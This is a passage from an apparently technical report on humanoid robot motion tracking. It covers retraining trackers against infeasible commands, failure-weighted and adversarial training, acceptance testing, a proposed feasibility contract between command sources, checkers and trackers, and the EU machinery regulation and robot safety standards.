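Retraining on a command that the robot can't physically follow requires a different reward. For example, if the reference motion drops into a crouch faster than free fall, no joint targets can make the robot keep up, and the usual height limit ends the training run whether the robot falls or stays upright. Practising this command with the ordinary reward can't teach a safe response, so the team has to decide what the robot should do instead.

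If the crouch in the reference is too fast, the robot could crouch more slowly than the reference. If the reference tips over, the robot could stop in a stable stance. If the robot has already begun to fall, it should take a recovery step. The table shows one way to use the verdicts for training as well as diagnosis.

| Verdict | Reference the tracker receives | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
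| Controller weakness | The original | Following it |
| Bad conversion | The repaired version, and sometimes the flawed one | Following the repaired version in both cases |
| Impossible command | The original | Carrying out the chosen response without falling |
| Unresolved | None until diagnosis is complete | Nothing yet |

For impossible commands, the training run should end only when the robot actually falls. The tracker also needs enough information to recognise these commands. With a one-second preview, it can detect a crouch that drops too fast, but it can't detect that the reference will still be on the floor five seconds later.

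### Practising the parts that fail

A long motion may contain a few difficult seconds among many easy ones. If training runs start at random moments, most of them practise movements the tracker already knows. In BeyondMimic, Liao and colleagues start more runs near the difficult parts:

1. Divide the reference into S bins, each one second long.
2. For each bin, count how many training runs started there and how many of those failed. Smooth the resulting failure rate over time, so that a few unlucky runs don't change it abruptly.
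3. Give each bin a weight based on its own failure rate and the rates of the next few bins.
4. Turn the weights into probabilities and mix in some uniform sampling, so that the tracker keeps practising the easy parts.
5. Draw the next starting bin from these probabilities.

The formulas for steps 3 and 4 are

w_s = r_s + γ r_{s+1} + γ² r_{s+2} + …

p_s = m/S + (1 − m) w_s / Σ_j w_j

Here r_s is the smoothed failure rate of bin s, γ sets how quickly the influence of later bins fades, and m is the share of uniform sampling. The sum for w_s covers a fixed number of bins. It includes later bins because a bad movement often causes a fall a moment later. If γ is 0.5, a failure rate of 100% in the tenth second also adds 0.5 to the weight of the ninth second and 0.25 to the eighth.

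In simulation, failure-weighted sampling cut the training needed for a short football celebration from 3,000 rounds to 1,500. On three routines of about three minutes each, trackers trained with uniform sampling still failed after 30,000 rounds. They got stuck on a cartwheel, a spinning jump and a balancing movement. Liao and colleagues used failure-weighted sampling to train trackers that completed the same routines after 8,000 to 10,000 rounds.

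They also tested trackers from this pipeline on a physical G1, on motions including two cartwheels in a row and a jump with a full turn. They give no success rates for these trials, and they compared the two kinds of sampling only in simulation.

### How impossible clips take over training

Failure-weighted sampling is based on the assumption that practice will eventually reduce failures. In an invented example, a 100-second reference has 90 easy seconds, eight hard but learnable ones, and two impossible ones. The example sets m to 0.1 and ignores the influence of later bins.

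| Part of the motion | Early failure rate | Early share of runs | Later failure rate | Later share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 easy seconds | 2% | 32% | 1% | 34% |
| 8 hard seconds | 40% | 42% | 4% | 10% |
| 2 impossible seconds | 100% | 26% | 100% | 56% |

As the tracker improves, the impossible seconds make up a growing share of the starting points, because their failure rate never falls. Eventually, more than half the runs start in the 2% of the motion where none can succeed. The waste could be greater in practice, because runs that start a little earlier also fail when they reach the impossible seconds, which adds weight to their starting bins too.

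This is a serious risk when the training clips come from a search for falls, because they will include impossible commands unless the team removes them. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (Amadio and Mingo Hoffman, 2026) first filters out unsuitable clips, then replays poorly tracked clips more often while still sampling some clips uniformly.

A cap on each bin's share of the runs gives further protection. If the cap is five times the uniform share, the two impossible seconds in the example can take at most 10% of the runs. The team can also send a clip back for diagnosis when its failure rate stops improving. It shouldn't delete the clip automatically, because some motions need longer training, as SuperMimic's turns did.

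### Training the arms and legs against each other

Failure-weighted sampling is a way to choose which existing motions to practise. An adversary can also create difficult combinations of commands. *Adversarial Locomotion and Motion Imitation for Humanoid Policy Learning* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this by dividing a humanoid's body between two controllers.

On the Unitree H1-2, one controller moves the 12 leg joints to follow velocity commands. The other moves nine joints in the waist, shoulders and elbows to follow recorded human movements. Large arm swings make it harder for the legs to keep the robot balanced, and fast walking shakes the upper body, making the arm movements less accurate.

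In the original formulation, each controller would train against an opponent that controls the other half of the body and tries to minimise the controller's reward. Shi and colleagues show that a process like this can approach an equilibrium under certain mathematical assumptions, but it worked badly in practice. An unrestricted upper-body opponent could end runs early or hit the legs with the arms. Shi and colleagues tried two limits on the opponent's strength, but the leg controllers trained under each had a 0% survival rate in simulation.

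They therefore replaced the learned opponent with recorded motions, which they introduce in order of difficulty:

1. Train the legs to walk without disturbances from the arms.
2. Play each recorded arm movement while the robot walks, and rank the movements by how long the robot stays up.
3. Train on groups of 40 movements, starting with the easiest. Move to a harder group when the average survival time reaches 80% of the maximum, and otherwise go back to easier ones.
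4. After the hardest group, make all the movements larger and start the list again.

The size of a movement depends on a factor a between 0 and 1:

q_target = q_default + a(q_recorded − q_default)

The arms stay in their default pose at a = 0 and receive the full recorded movement at a = 1. To train the upper body, the researchers gradually widen the range of walking speeds, up to 0.7 m/s forwards or backwards. They then repeat the process, using the newly trained controller for each half of the body to disturb the other half. Three rounds took about 17 hours.

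The table shows how often the simulated H1-2 stayed upright while performing arm movements from 1,122 recordings. The hard setting uses faster walking and rougher ground than the medium one.

| Training | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| One controller for the whole body | 97.6% | 94.9% |
| Separate controllers, legs from round 1 | 92.7% | 87.4% |
| Separate controllers, legs from round 2 | 97.7% | 92.3% |
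| Separate controllers, legs from round 3 | 98.5% | 97.2% |
| Separate controllers, arm movements in random order at full size | 96.5% | 84.8% |

With the body divided between two controllers, the robot fell more often after the first round than it did with one whole-body controller. The advantage of two controllers in the hard setting appeared only in the third round. Presenting the movements in order of difficulty also mattered. For a team retraining a tracker, this suggests starting with small versions of the edits that caused falls and enlarging them as the tracker improves.

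Shi and colleagues also show the physical H1-2 walking in different directions while its arms follow recorded movements or an operator, but they report no success rates. They write that the method performs less well in highly dynamic whole-body tasks such as dancing.

This is partly adversarial command training. The disturbances come from commands, and the ranking by survival time measures how dangerous each arm movement is. But the final method doesn't optimise any movement to cause a fall. It also gives the legs only velocity commands, so it doesn't show what happens when a reference motion puts a foot in the wrong place.

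### Training against faulty sensors and motors

The adversary that waited until the G1 reached the stairs was also part of a training method. *Keep on Going*, the later version of that work by Zhang, Cao and colleagues, alternates between training the adversary to make the robot fall while keeping the controller fixed, and training the controller to withstand the attacks while keeping the adversary fixed.

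They compared this training with ordinary random disturbances on a physical G1 walking over five kinds of terrain.

| Terrain | Random disturbances | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 54% | 90% |
| Stairs | 47% | 84% |
| Gravel | 71% | 93% |
| Sand | 73% | 90% |
| Grass | 82% | 95% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise this as a 40% improvement in success. The average rises from 65.4% to 90.4%, a gain of 25 percentage points, or about 38% relative to the starting rate. They describe five groups of ten trials per terrain, but 50 pass-or-fail trials can't produce odd percentages such as 47% or 93%, so the exact rates should be treated with some caution, even though the differences are large.

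They also tested whole-body tracking on a physical robot with a 120-second dance. The robot lost its balance after 65 seconds when using the tracker trained with random disturbances. With the adversarially trained tracker, it finished the dance and had 32% less tracking error. This is encouraging, but it covers only one dance, and they don't say how many times they repeated it.

Neither result shows that the robot can handle bad commands, because Zhang and colleagues' adversary disturbs only the sensors and motors.

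The training might still help with some dangerous commands. On ANYmal, velocity commands caused falls only in combination with another disturbance, so a controller that tolerates sensor errors might prevent some of those falls. A direct test of command robustness would need an adversary that edits the reference within limits taken from logs.

### Changing the tracker or the command source

A tracker trained on references with added noise learns to ignore errors that vary from moment to moment. The tracker in *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* receives past reference frames as well as future ones, which could help it detect a sudden jump. But a planner can produce a smooth squat that is too deep, and training on random noise does little to stop the tracker from following it.

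When a planner's motions are feasible but unfamiliar, it makes sense to train the tracker on them, as Lu and colleagues did. When the motions are impossible, it is better to change the command source so that it stops producing them.

One way is to train the source on movements that a tracker has already executed, as Liao and colleagues do in the second half of BeyondMimic. They train trackers on walking motions, record the trackers' rollouts in simulation, and use the recordings to train a diffusion model, which generates a movement by gradually removing noise. The model predicts the robot's future movement and the joint targets that should produce it. A user can steer the model by penalising differences between the predicted speed and the requested one.

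A model trained on executed movements can still fail on new ones. In a simulated test with forward, backward and turning commands, the model succeeded in 80% of 50 runs when it represented the robot by the positions of its body parts, but in none when it used joint angles. Liao and colleagues suggest that steering pushed the joint-angle model further from the movements it had learned.

In unfamiliar situations, such as when the robot had fallen or a gantry blocked its path, the diffusion model mostly kept the robot still, whereas controllers trained by reinforcement learning often move erratically. Staying still helps an operator pick the robot up safely, but it would not help a robot that must step to avoid falling.

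A command source can also learn more directly from how well the tracker performs its motions. Software would run each generated motion through the tracker in simulation and reward the source when the robot stays upright and completes the task. But the source may adapt to the tracker's quirks. SONIC's side steps fall far short of the commanded distance, so a source trained this way might learn to request much longer ones. If an update later fixed the short steps, those commands could send the robot too far. Retraining the source also wouldn't protect the robot when a person steers it with a joystick, because those commands don't come from the source.

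### Separating useful changes from incidental ones

A retrained tracker often differs from the old one in several ways, so a team may credit the search for an improvement that came from something else. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman avoided this problem by changing one design choice at a time. They trained each version of their G1 tracker on the same 11,151 motions and tested it in simulation on 1,024 others.

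| Change to the tracker | Effect in simulation |
|---|---|
| Remove joint speeds from the reference | Errors rose by about 7% to 15% |
| Remove the history of recent states and commands | Errors rose by about 10% to 50% |
| Extend the history from 10 to 20 steps | Small and mixed changes |
| Apply joint corrections to a fixed pose instead of the reference pose | Mostly small increases in joint and body errors |
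| First train a teacher with extra information | Mixed changes of no more than 8% |
| Use stiffer joints | Similar tracking, with peak torque 13% higher |
| Apply random forces to the hands during training | Little change in tracking |

Joint speeds and a short history clearly helped, but the longer history and the teacher added complexity for little benefit. A second training run with a different random seed showed the same trends.

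Every version completed all 1,024 motions without falling, so the study can't show which changes prevent falls. The test used ordinary motions without pushes. A team that tested a retrained tracker only this way could miss both an improvement and a new weakness.

Training with random hand forces barely changed the simulation results, but it made a large difference when the researchers hung weights from the physical robot's hand. With a 4 kg weight, the elbow moved 6.6° with this training and 15.5° without it. They ran this test once per tracker, so the exact difference is uncertain.

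Stiffer joints also caused problems that did not show up in average tracking error. During a crouch on the physical G1, peak torque rose from 54.5 to 75.2 newton-metres, and the ankles oscillated more. A recovery step could need that torque, so a team should record peak torque even if the robot follows ordinary motions accurately.

### Learning the wrong lesson

A tracker can learn to avoid the falls that one search found without becoming more robust in general. For example, if the first search finds only forward falls during fast crouches, the tracker may learn to lean back whenever it crouches, which prevents those falls but makes backward ones more likely. The ANYmal controller had a similar problem when a new adversary pushed it to the other side.

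Zhang and colleagues warn that a weak adversary can cause this kind of overfitting. If the adversary stops improving, the controller learns to resist only the few attacks it meets. They therefore give the adversary a separate reward for making the robot unsafe, as well as an incentive to lower the controller's performance. For a command search, a team can combine failures from several independent searches and keep earlier failures in the training set.

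Too many attacks can make a controller overcautious. Zhang and colleagues also trained walking controllers against an adversary that attacked at every step. Without disturbances, these controllers performed worse than one trained with random disturbances. The drop in performance was smaller when the adversary had to select which steps to attack. In whole-body training, they varied the adversary's penalty for each attack. Performance was best at an intermediate value, because a low penalty allowed too many attacks and a high one left too few for the controller to learn from.

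If the test counts only falls, an overly cautious tracker can look successful. For example, a tracker that never lowers its pelvis below 0.5 m will not fall in a deep squat, but it also won't pick anything up from the floor. The team therefore also has to measure whether the robot still performs the movement.

### The acceptance test

The team should write the acceptance rules before retraining. It should also give a second tracker the same amount of extra training, but without the commands from the search. Without this comparison, the team could not tell whether an improvement came from those commands or from the extra training alone. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman needed about 25 hours on one graphics processor for each training run, so training two trackers of that size from two random seeds each would take about 100 hours.

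Replaying the old failures shows only whether the tracker learned those particular commands, so the team has to run a new search against the retrained tracker, with the same limits and number of rollouts as before. Suppose the first search found reliable falls in 60 of 200 motions. After retraining, only five of the 60 old commands still cause a fall, but a new search finds falls in 48 of the 200 motions. Retraining has then fixed 92% of the old failures but reduced the number of vulnerable motions by only 20%.

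Before the first search, the team should set aside some motions, along with any duplicates of them, and exclude them from both the search and the retraining. Searching these motions for the first time after retraining shows whether the improvement extends beyond the clips used in training.

To check ordinary performance, the team should rerun the test that measured the starting rate on the retrained tracker, with the same noise and delay. They can compare falls, tracking error, peak torque, squat depth and step length. For impossible commands, the test should check whether the robot responds in the chosen way. If it is supposed to stop, it has to reach a stable stance and stay there.

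Hardware trials should run the old and new trackers on the same commands, in random order, with the robot attached to a safety hoist. The operator shouldn't know which tracker is running. The commands should include ordinary motions, feasible motions that caused falls in simulation, and a few impossible commands with a planned safe response. Fifty independent runs per tracker can distinguish a fall rate of 40% from one of 10%, but can't reliably distinguish 4% from 2%.

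If the new tracker fails any part of the test, the team can diagnose the failures and train again. The next acceptance test will then need new untouched motions, because the old ones will have influenced the retraining.

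## Who must guarantee that a command is feasible

An acceptance test covers one tracker and the commands its sources sent at the time. When a new VLA, a new operator or a tracker update arrives, someone has to make sure the robot still stays upright. That duty could fall on the command source, a checker between the source and the tracker, the tracker itself, or the company that assembles the system. The contract and interface described here are proposals, and no published study appears to have tested either on a humanoid.

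### Four places to put the duty

The argument for making the command source responsible is that it has access to the goal. If a VLA is directing the robot to reach a box on the floor, it can have the robot walk closer, bend less or use the other hand. The tracker has no information about the box, so it can't make these choices. But the source can't fully guarantee feasibility on its own. Even if it keeps every joint within the robot's limits, the robot may still fall because the particular tracker in use can't follow the motion.

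The advantage of a checker is that every command passes through it, whether the command comes from a VLA, a joystick or a faulty script. Engineers can also keep it simpler than the networks on either side, which makes it easier to test. Its weakness is that it has to predict what another piece of software will do.

The tracker acts last, just before the motors. If it kept the robot from falling under every command, nobody would have to rely on the operator or the AI model to send only feasible commands. However, some commands are physically impossible, so the tracker would have to deviate from them to keep the robot upright. A tracker could then meet the guarantee by standing still whenever a command looked unusual. The guarantee also can't hold from every state, because a robot that is already toppling may fall whatever the tracker does.

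The last party that could guarantee feasibility is the integrator, the company that combines the robot, the AI model and any tools into a working system. Only the integrator knows the floor, the loads, the software versions and the people who will operate the robot. That knowledge matters because some falls happen only when several causes combine. The ANYmal robot, for example, fell only when velocity commands coincided with another disturbance. But the integrator may be unable to inspect the neural networks it buys.

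| Who gives the guarantee | VLA update | Operator's sudden movement | Tracker update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command source | Holds only after new tests with the tracker | Fails, because the operator can't feel that the robot has one foot in the air | May fail without any change in the source |
| Checker | Holds unless the new VLA sends commands that the checker misjudges | Holds if the checker decides within one control step and has a fallback ready | Fails until engineers match the checker to the new tracker |
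| Tracker | Holds | Holds if the robot can still recover | Needs new evidence from the start |
| Integrator | Holds if the integrator tests before installing | Depends entirely on software that acts in time | Holds if the supplier announces the update and the integrator can postpone it |

None of the four can guarantee alone that a command is feasible through all three events. The tracker's supplier is best placed to find out what the tracker can follow, a checker can enforce those limits in time, and the integrator can test the combination. To work together, they need a written statement of what each may rely on.

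### A contract between the layers

Let x be the robot's measured state and c a new command. P(x) is the set of commands permitted from that state, and R is the set of states from which the fallback works. The contract then has three clauses:

1. If c is in P(x), the tracker follows it with an error of at most d, and the probability of a fall is at most ε.
2. If c is not in P(x) but x is in R, the tracker runs the fallback. The robot comes to a stable stand within T seconds, and the probability of a fall is at most ε_f.
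3. While the tracker follows a permitted command, the robot stays in R unless it falls.

The third clause uses the same idea as model predictive shielding. Without this clause, a robot could obey a permitted command and end up moving too fast to stop. All three clauses apply only under stated conditions, such as a level floor, a maximum load and a maximum delay.

The supplier can run the tracker in simulation from many saved states and permit only commands that succeed with some margin, without finding the exact boundary of P(x). A smaller permitted set is still safe, but the robot will reject more commands. A supplier could satisfy the contract by permitting almost nothing, so the buyer should add a list of tasks that the tracker must accept.

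The contract also has to define the fall probability. A limit of 0.1% per command means little unless the contract states how long a command lasts and how the testers chose the commands.

### Why fixed speed limits are not enough

A fixed limit permits the same commands in every state. Suppose that a tracker can walk steadily at any speed from 1 m/s backwards to 1 m/s forwards, but can absorb a sudden change of only 0.6 m/s. At speed v, it can accept any new speed within its range that satisfies

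v − 0.6 ≤ u ≤ v + 0.6

where u is the newly commanded speed. When the robot walks forwards at 1 m/s, this allows 0.4 to 1 m/s. When it walks backwards at 1 m/s, it allows −1 to −0.4 m/s. No speed is in both ranges, and even a sudden command to stop breaks the limit in both cases.

A fixed speed limit has to allow for the largest possible jump, from full speed one way to full speed the other. In this example, the highest safe limit is 0.3 m/s in each direction, less than a third of the robot's top speed.

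Limiting how fast the command changes would solve this simple case, but the safe rate also depends on the robot's state. In the pick-up example, crouching from a standing height of 0.79 m to 0.30 m in 0.4 seconds is faster than free fall. From a half-crouch at 0.50 m, reaching 0.30 m takes at least 0.34 seconds, so the free-fall limit no longer rules out doing it in 0.4 seconds.

The dangerous rates don't always lie above some threshold either. In Weng and colleagues' simulations, one Cassie controller fell only at intermediate switching frequencies.

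Fixed limits are still useful as a first check because they take almost no computing time and catch large errors, such as a value in the wrong unit.

### An example interface

Suppose a supplier sells a tracker for a humanoid the size of the G1. The tracker accepts velocity commands and a pelvis height. The values below are invented, and a real supplier would have to derive them from tests.

| Item | Illustrative value | Who can check it |
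|---|---|---|
| Accepted commands | Forward speed from −0.4 to 0.8 m/s, sideways speed up to 0.3 m/s, turning up to 0.6 rad/s, pelvis height from 0.40 to 0.79 m. Heights below 0.60 m only while the robot moves slower than 0.1 m/s | The command source can check the ranges. The checker can also compare them with the robot's estimated speed |
| Rate limits | Speed changes by up to 1.0 m/s² and pelvis height by up to 0.3 m/s. Both limits halve while the trunk is more than 5° from its commanded tilt | Checker |
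| Starting states | Trunk within 15° of its commanded tilt, at least one foot on the floor, no leg motor above 80% of its torque limit | Checker, from the robot's sensors |
| Delay | Each command is at most 60 ms old on arrival. The fallback starts after 100 ms without a new command | Checker, if the clocks agree |
| Working conditions | Level floor, friction coefficient of at least 0.5, up to 1 kg in each hand | Integrator |
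| Promise | Speed error below 0.15 m/s one second after a change ends, and at most a 0.1% chance of a fall per ten-second command | Supplier in simulation, integrator in trials on the robot |
| Fallback | Slow down at 1.0 m/s², then stand still at the present height within 2 s, with at most a 0.5% chance of a fall | Supplier and integrator |
| Software versions | Tracker 3.2, checker 3.2 and motor firmware 1.8, tested with VLA 5.1 | Integrator, with an automatic check at start-up |
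| Test evidence | No falls in 2,995 random permitted commands or in 598 interruptions, and no reliable fall from a search inside the permitted set | Integrator, by repeating the tests in the same simulator |

The numbers of tests follow from the formula for random sampling. At 95% confidence, 2,995 independent commands without a fall support an upper limit of 0.1% on the fall rate, and 598 interruptions without a fall support a limit of 0.5%. Both limits are averages, so they can miss a single permitted command that topples the robot nearly every time. The search covers that risk.

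Suppose the robot is walking forwards at 0.7 m/s when a startled operator commands it to walk backwards at 0.4 m/s and lower its pelvis from 0.79 to 0.45 m. Each number is inside its accepted range. The checker spreads the change of speed over 1.1 seconds. It rejects the crouch, which would take at least 1.1 seconds, because the robot will be slower than 0.1 m/s for only 0.2 seconds as it reverses. The robot therefore walks backwards without crouching.

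The checker also has to report what it did. If it refuses a VLA's crouch command without reporting the refusal, the VLA may go on to close the robot's hand above the object. A useful report gives the outcome (accepted, changed or refused) and the limit that applied.

The checker and tracker have the same version number here because a tracker update also requires a new checker. A new VLA needs a lighter test. The integrator can run the VLA in simulation with the checker on and count how often the checker intervenes. A sharp rise suggests the new VLA will do its tasks badly, even if the robot never falls.

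### Working out who was at fault

After a fall, the parties can compare the contract with a recording. For every control step, the log should contain:

- the command as the source sent it, with the time and the name of the source
- the command that reached the tracker, with the checker's decision and reason
- the robot's estimated state, the tracker's output, the motor torques and the foot contacts
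- the versions of all the software and the moment any fallback began

The integrator should add what the robot can't record reliably, such as the load, the state of the floor, and whether somebody touched the robot.

| What the log shows | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| The command was outside the permitted set, but the checker let it through | Checker |
| The command and the conditions were within the contract, and the robot fell | Tracker |
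| The fallback began in a state where it should have worked, and the robot fell | The tracker's fallback |
| The robot was already outside the permitted starting states | The previous command, or a push |
| The floor or the load was outside the stated conditions | Integrator, or whoever runs the site |
| A software version was not on the tested list | Whoever installed it |

This table omits the command source because, under the contract, an infeasible command should lead to a refusal or a safe stop. The source is therefore responsible for failed tasks but not for falls. If a buyer skips the checker, the source becomes responsible for falls too and has to be added to the table.

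A single fall on a permitted command doesn't prove that the tracker exceeds its guaranteed limit on the fall rate. At a limit of 0.1%, ten falls are expected in 10,000 commands. Twenty or more would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time, assuming independent commands, so the supplier should then have to explain them. The team can also replay the saved state and command in simulation, with the old and new software versions, to see whether an update caused the fall.

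### What European law requires

An engineering contract can't remove legal duties. In the European Union, the main law on machinery is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). From 20 January 2027, it replaces a 2006 directive and binds companies directly in every member state. Machines designed specially for research and temporary laboratory use are exempt, but a humanoid on general sale probably doesn't become exempt just because a laboratory buys it.

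The regulation places the main duty on the manufacturer, which is whoever makes a machine and either sells it under its own name or puts it into service for its own use. An integrator that joins several machines into one working whole can therefore be a manufacturer. Leaving out the AI model doesn't necessarily reduce the robot maker's duties, because an assembly still counts as a machine if it lacks only the software for an application that its manufacturer foresaw.

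The regulation requires manufacturers to make their machines "stable enough to avoid overturning, falling or uncontrolled movements" during any action involving the machine. It calls for anchoring machines whose shape makes them unstable, but anchoring doesn't work for a robot that has to walk. Where the state of the art doesn't allow full compliance, manufacturers must come as close as possible. The regulation does not set an acceptable fall rate or mention commands that a controller cannot follow.

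Manufacturers must design control systems so that reasonably foreseeable human errors don't lead to hazardous situations, and a startled operator jerking an arm is easy to foresee. They must first try to remove a hazard by design, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risk. Telling operators in the manual to move smoothly is therefore a weak defence if a rate limit would have prevented the fall.

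Remote-controlled mobile machines must also stop automatically if the driver loses control or an expected signal doesn't arrive in time. For a humanoid, cutting the power could cause the fall that the stop is meant to prevent. The rules on emergency stops allow a better response, because the stop must not create additional risks and may trigger protective movements.

A VLA update can shift the manufacturer's duties to someone else. The European Union calls a change a "substantial modification" if it meets all of these conditions:

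- it happens after the machine has gone on sale or into service, by physical or digital means
- the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it
- it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk
- it requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or additional measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough

Anyone who makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the machine, or for the part of an assembly that the change affects. Non-professional users who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt.

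Suppose a warehouse company installs its own VLA, finds that the robot now falls during fast crouches, and adds a filter to keep it upright. If the robot's maker had not planned for this, the warehouse company may well have become the manufacturer. If the maker had published a permitted set and the new VLA's commands stayed inside it, the company would have a good argument that nothing substantial had changed. A tracker update that the maker planned and supplied would leave the duty with the maker. These conclusions rest on one reading of the definition, and courts or authorities may take a different view.

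The regulation also requires the machine to be able to keep a record of safety software versions for five years after each upload. For safety software in machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, it must keep data on safety-related decisions for one year. Both records serve only to show an authority that the machine complies, so suppliers who want to settle a dispute among themselves need to agree on their own log.

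It is unclear how these rules treat a learned tracker. If a machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, an outside body has to take part in the assessment. The regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving", so a tracker that learned before sale and has not changed since might or might not count as self-evolving.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended both the machinery rules and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It moves machinery to a part of the AI Act where most requirements for high-risk AI no longer apply directly. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational safety in Europe, explains that a manufacturer should in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules, and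 these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. An AI system performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it serves only automation, convenience or performance. A learned checker meant to prevent falls that could injure someone would probably qualify, while a VLA that only chooses how to tidy a shelf probably would not. A tracker serves both kinds of purpose, since the same network performs the task and keeps the robot upright.

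### Voluntary standards and drafts

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. But if the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a machine that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise.

ISO 10218, the established standard for industrial robots, divides safety work between the manufacturer and the integrator. RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) announces its first major revision since 2011. Part 1 deals with hazards in intended use and in misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee, according to the scope reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Robotics* (2025). Part 2 covers misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee (scope on the Standards New Zealand site). ANSI, the American standards institute, lists design, commissioning, operation and maintenance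 among the subjects of Part 2.

This split fits the contract above, since the supplier describes what the robot can do and the integrator is responsible for its use. But the standard was not written for robots that balance. According to the proposal for a new standard published by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots.

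The new standard would be ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, a description that fits humanoids well. In June 2026, ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, listed it as a committee draft, so national bodies can comment and the text can still change. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began on 9 January 2026. Neither draft has been published as a standard, so makers cannot be held to either.

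The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. It would therefore not cover a humanoid that a person steers continuously by joystick, but it would cover the same robot driven by a VLA in a factory. It also excludes use outside industrial workplaces, including homes. Integration requirements are planned for a separate Part 2, so the draft doesn't yet settle who has to test a robot and a VLA together.

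| Document | Status | Bearing on command feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | Binding law, applies from 20 January 2027 | Requires stability and protection against foreseeable errors, mainly from the manufacturer |
| Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | Binding law, in force since July 2026 | Calls for AI requirements for machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Published voluntary standard | Divides duties between manufacturer and integrator, but not for balancing robots |
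| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 | Covers balancing robots in industry, but not continuous control by an operator alone |

### What the manual has to add

The legal rules that come closest to requiring a permitted set are those for manuals. The European Union's machinery regulation requires the instructions to describe the intended use, give the conditions in which the machine is stable during use, testing and foreseeable breakdowns, and warn against misuse that experience has shown might occur. Sales literature may not contradict the instructions on safety.

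The regulation doesn't prescribe the form of these conditions, so a maker could try to meet it by listing a top speed, a payload and a type of floor. The buyer would then have to find out whether the robot can reverse from that speed, or crouch while carrying that payload.

A buyer can compare a manual with the example interface. The manual should make clear whether the limits change with the robot's state, which tracker version they apply to, how the robot handles a command outside them, and what tests support them. If it leaves any of this out, neither the regulation nor the published scope of the draft standard supplies the missing information. The buyer then has to get it in writing from the supplier or measure it before letting a VLA or an operator drive the robot near people.
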